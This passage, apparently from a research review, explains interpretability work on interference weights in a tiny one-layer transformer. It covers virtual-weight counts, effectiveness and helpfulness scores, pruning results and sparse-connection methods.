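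Olah and colleagues also tried four scores that take less compute: the size of the weight, its average effect, its average effect with more emphasis on strong activations of the target, and how often it has any effect. These scores were better at keeping the weights that mattered most to the loss than at finding every real weight. They describe all of these results as preliminary.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) repeats the experiment and reproduces the overlap, but it could do so reliably only by keeping the compressing matrix fixed at its starting values. It also trains a ranking of the weights instead of using a formula. Keeping only the highest-ranked weights gave a lower loss than keeping all of them, so some of the spurious weights were raising the loss. The paper points out that removing weights one at a time ignores how they act together, and the same problem arises in language models.

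### The model and its 331 million connections

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Nicholas Turner, Jeffrey Wu and Joshua Batson scored the connections of a transformer small enough to expand completely. It has one layer, 256 dimensions, four attention heads, 1,024 ReLU neurons, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and about 2.9 million parameters. They trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and code. It has no normalisation layers, so its virtual weights are exact products of its matrices.

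Because neurons can be polysemantic, Turner and colleagues replaced the MLP with a transcoder that has 4,096 latents, or four per neuron. Some of these latents may copy neurons, as many transcoder latents do in the larger models that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined. The other units are the input tokens, the 1,024 token positions and the possible next tokens, none of which need a dictionary. In total there are 5,120 inputs (tokens and positions), 4,096 latents and 4,096 outputs (possible next tokens), with six kinds of connection between them.

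| Connection | Number of virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Token or position to next token, directly | 21.0 million |
| Token or position to latent, directly | 21.0 million |
| Latent to next token | 16.8 million |
| Token or position to next token, through one of the four heads | 83.9 million |
| Token or position to latent, through one of the four heads | 83.9 million |
| Pairs of tokens or positions that determine where a head attends | 104.9 million |
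| Total | 331.4 million |

There are more than 100 virtual weights for each of the model's parameters, so training could not set them independently. For example, the direct connections from tokens to next tokens form a table with 16.8 million entries, computed from embedding and unembedding matrices that together contain about 2.1 million numbers. Any change to a token's vector alters its connection to all 4,096 possible next tokens.

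### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues give each virtual weight two scores. Effectiveness measures how much the weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse:

effectiveness = ½ × average over text of Varₚ(a)

Here a lists how much the weight adds to the score of each possible next token, and p lists the model's probabilities for those tokens. Varₚ(a) is the variance of the additions, weighted by the probabilities:

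Varₚ(a) = Σ pⱼaⱼ² − (Σ pⱼaⱼ)²

The variance is zero if the weight adds the same amount to every token's score, as it should be, because such a change doesn't affect the probabilities. The formula approximates the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight, which measures how much the two probability distributions differ. It comes from the Fisher information, which describes how sensitive the predictions are to small changes in the scores. Turner and colleagues averaged the formula's value over 537 million tokens.

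For a weight w that affects only one next token, j, the formula becomes

effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s²pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

where s is the activation of the source, which is 1 when the source is a token and that token is present. A weight of 1 towards a next token with a probability of 30% scores about 0.1 nats each time the source appears. The same weight towards a next token with a probability of 0.01% scores 0.00005, about 2,000 times less.

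Helpfulness is the average change in the prediction loss when the weight is removed. A positive value means the loss rises without the weight, so the weight helps. For a weight towards a single next token, the change at each position is

ln(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw if j is the correct next token

ln(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))) if it is not

With w = 1, s = 1 and pⱼ = 30%, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.79 when j is correct and lowers it by 0.21 when j is wrong. If the probability were always 30%, the weight would help on average only if j were correct more than 21% of the time. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so estimating the sign reliably takes a lot of text. No such shortcut exists for weights that lead to latents or determine attention, so Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of samples instead.

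### From "IN" to "utions"

The clearest interference weight appeared when the model predicted the last token of "ACETYLCHOLINE". The preceding token is "IN" and the correct next token is "E", but the largest direct connection from "IN" leads to "utions".

In the training set, "utions" never follows "IN", so the second part of the helpfulness formula never applies and a positive weight can only increase the loss. The increase is small because other parts of the model push the probability of "utions" close to zero. The weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN".

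Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size gives a much more sensible list. "T" comes first and "E" second, and the other top entries are also upper-case continuations. "E" ranks high because all three paths through the model give it a fairly high score, although none ranks it first. The top token is "Mrs" for the direct path, "ely" for the attention heads and "ATION" for the MLP.

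This example is strong evidence that interference weights exist in trained transformers. Its source and target are both tokens, so a faulty dictionary can't explain it. The loss was still falling when Turner and colleagues stopped training, so a longer run might have weakened this weight. However, when Olah and colleagues trained their first toy network to convergence, its interference weights became more regular but did not disappear.

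### Large weights can matter or cancel out

A weight's size is sometimes a good guide to how helpful it is. One latent in the model responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights, which lead to a Chinese full stop and fragments of Chinese characters, are also among its most helpful. Another latent responds to word endings in European languages, especially French, yet its largest weights lead to Arabic script. Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size moves the Arabic tokens down the list, but some harmful weights remain near the top.

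A third latent fires strongly on newlines in blocks of code declarations. Position alone can't make it fire, even though its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text. Position reaches the latent both directly and through attention, and the two contributions almost exactly cancel, leaving at most about 30% of the input it needs to fire.

Negative weights explain why the latent is active on newlines but not on other whitespace tokens. Both kinds of token attend to similar pieces of code, such as "public" and ");", and receive similar input from attention. Strong negative weights from the other whitespace tokens keep the latent off on those tokens. The newline's own direct weight is small and positive, so a list of the largest positive inputs would not show this mechanism.

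Turner and colleagues checked the general pattern by measuring the helpfulness of 1,111 weights chosen to cover the whole range of effectiveness. The least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss. In the middle range, some weights were helpful and others harmful. The most effective weights were all helpful, and in each of the six kinds of connection, the top helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

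### How many connections remain

To see how many connections the model needs, Turner and colleagues removed virtual weights from least to most effective and measured the loss on new text.

| Virtual weights kept | Number left | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.070 |
| 1% | 3.3 million | Large |

Removing the smallest weights first instead did far more damage at the same density. The test is somewhat generous because it added the transcoder's reconstruction error back at every token, so the pruned connections did not need to reproduce it.

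The remaining 15% is still about 17 times the original model's parameter count. Keeping only 1%, which cuts the expanded model to roughly the original size, ruined its predictions. Removing ineffective connections therefore doesn't make the model small enough for anyone to read weight by weight.

Turner and colleagues then asked whether a better score could remove more. They measured the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen weights on a billion tokens. Of these, 47.6% helped on average and 12.7% had no effect.

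The 47.6% figure is less impressive than it looks, because about 55% of the weights with any effect helped, and pure noise around zero would give 50%. Counting only weights whose estimated helpfulness is reliably above zero still leaves tens of percent, according to Turner and colleagues. They conclude that no way of scoring individual weights is likely to do much better in this basis (this choice of units).

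In the sample, however, 2.43% of the weights accounted for 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% accounted for 99%. In the full model, those shares would be about 8 million and 45 million weights.

The trained model's loss is 4.94 nats lower than that of guessing uniformly among the 4,096 tokens. If the effects of individual weights added up, losing 10% of the helpfulness would raise the loss by about 0.5 nats, a serious increase for a model with a loss of 3.38. Losing 1% would raise it by about 0.05, close to the 0.07 measured with 15% of the weights left. The 13.6% figure is therefore the better guide to how many connections the model needs, while the 2.43% figure describes how concentrated the benefit is.

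The sample may also understate that concentration. It contains about one weight in 43,000, so it probably missed most of the few hundred most important ones. If those provide a large share of the benefit, fewer than 2.43% of the weights would provide 90% of it.

Some weights may also be helpful only because they correct for other weights. Shi and colleagues describe an example in the small network that Elhage and colleagues trained to compute absolute values. A feature excites an unrelated output, and another neuron suppresses that output. Removing only the suppressing connection would increase the error, so it would count as helpful. But its only purpose is to cancel interference, and the network might do equally well if both connections were removed. Such corrections could make up part of the tens of percent of weights that count as helpful, but testing one weight at a time can't show how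 large that part is.

The connection density that Turner and colleagues report depends on the choice of units as well as the model. They suggest that the same model might need far fewer connections if the units were, say, languages or parts of speech instead of individual tokens. They also note that several of the transcoder's latents are still polysemantic.

### Consequences for write and read counts

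Write and read counts would also include interference weights. In the tiny model, a read count for "IN" would include "utions", and a write count for the newline latent would include positions whose contributions cancel. Both counts would describe the weights correctly but would be misleading about how the model uses them.

A stricter threshold would not separate spurious weights from useful ones, because the largest weight from "IN" is spurious and Turner and colleagues found useful weights at every size. A null control would not help either, because the alignment between the vectors for "IN" and "utions" is real. Training produced it as a side effect of fitting other tokens into the same 256 dimensions.

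Direct counts also leave out most of the connections. In the tiny model, 82% of the virtual weights pass through attention heads or determine where the heads attend. A token can influence a latent through a head even if the token's direction is perpendicular to the latent's.

One remedy is to weight each connection by how often it is used. Expected residual attribution (ERA) multiplies a virtual weight by the average activation of its source, counting only tokens where the target is active. A weight of 0.05 whose source averages 10 on those tokens scores 0.5, while a weight of 0.5 whose source averages 0.1 scores 0.05. A variant called TWERA gives more influence to tokens where the target is strongly active. Turner and colleagues found their effectiveness score quantitatively similar to ERA and TWERA, which take less computation.

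These corrections make the count depend on text as well as on the weights. *Circuit Insights* (2025) points out that TWERA can differ greatly from the original weights, so its results depend on the data used to compute the activation statistics. This probably can't be avoided, because whether a connection matters depends on the input text.

### Unused connections in a larger model

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger commercial model from Anthropic, shows signs of the same problem. According to Turner and colleagues, Anthropic researchers had earlier found that many of its virtual weights went unused across millions of tokens because the two features they connect never fired together. The researchers suggested that these were interference weights but did not test their effect on the loss.

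The suggestion is plausible for positive weights. If the source fires and the target stays off, the connection has contributed nothing. If the target could not fire without the source, the two would often be active together, even if both were rare. But a strong negative weight may be the reason the target stays off. Counting it as unused would discard a working connection, like the ones that keep the newline latent off on other whitespace.

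Features that matter only in unusual text are also a problem. A feature that fires once in a hundred million tokens would probably not appear in a sample of a few million, so all of its connections would look unused.

### Sparse connections by design

Researchers can also limit the number of connections during training instead of filtering them afterwards. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes transformers trained with nearly all weights kept at zero. Their circuits for particular tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss. Turner and colleagues note that sparser weights make the model less capable, and that a replication by Drori found that the small circuits can misrepresent what the model computes.

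The forum post *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* applies the idea to the dictionary rather than to the model itself. Training restricts which latents can connect, so any two latents are either connected or not, without a chosen cut-off. The writers and readers of each latent could then be counted exactly, but the counts would describe the transcoder, and the original model might still use other connections.

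### Why there is no depth profile

The tiny model has only one layer, so it can't show how the share of useful connections changes with depth. Because all of its latents are in that layer, they don't connect to each other. They receive input from tokens and positions and write only to the predictions. The model therefore has none of the layer-to-layer connections counted by write density and read density.

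Repeating the measurement in a deeper model would take a lot of computation. With 16,384 latents in each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, the 325 pairs of layers would have about 87 billion direct connections between latents, plus those that pass through attention. Larger models also normalise the residual stream, so the strength of a connection varies from token to token. Turner and colleagues say that their two scores don't scale well to the largest models.

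It would take less compute to sample a few thousand connections from each pair of layers and measure their helpfulness, as Turner and colleagues did for one layer. Each pair would need its own sample because a connection between adjacent layers and one across 20 layers could differ in how often they are used and how much later layers dampen their effect.
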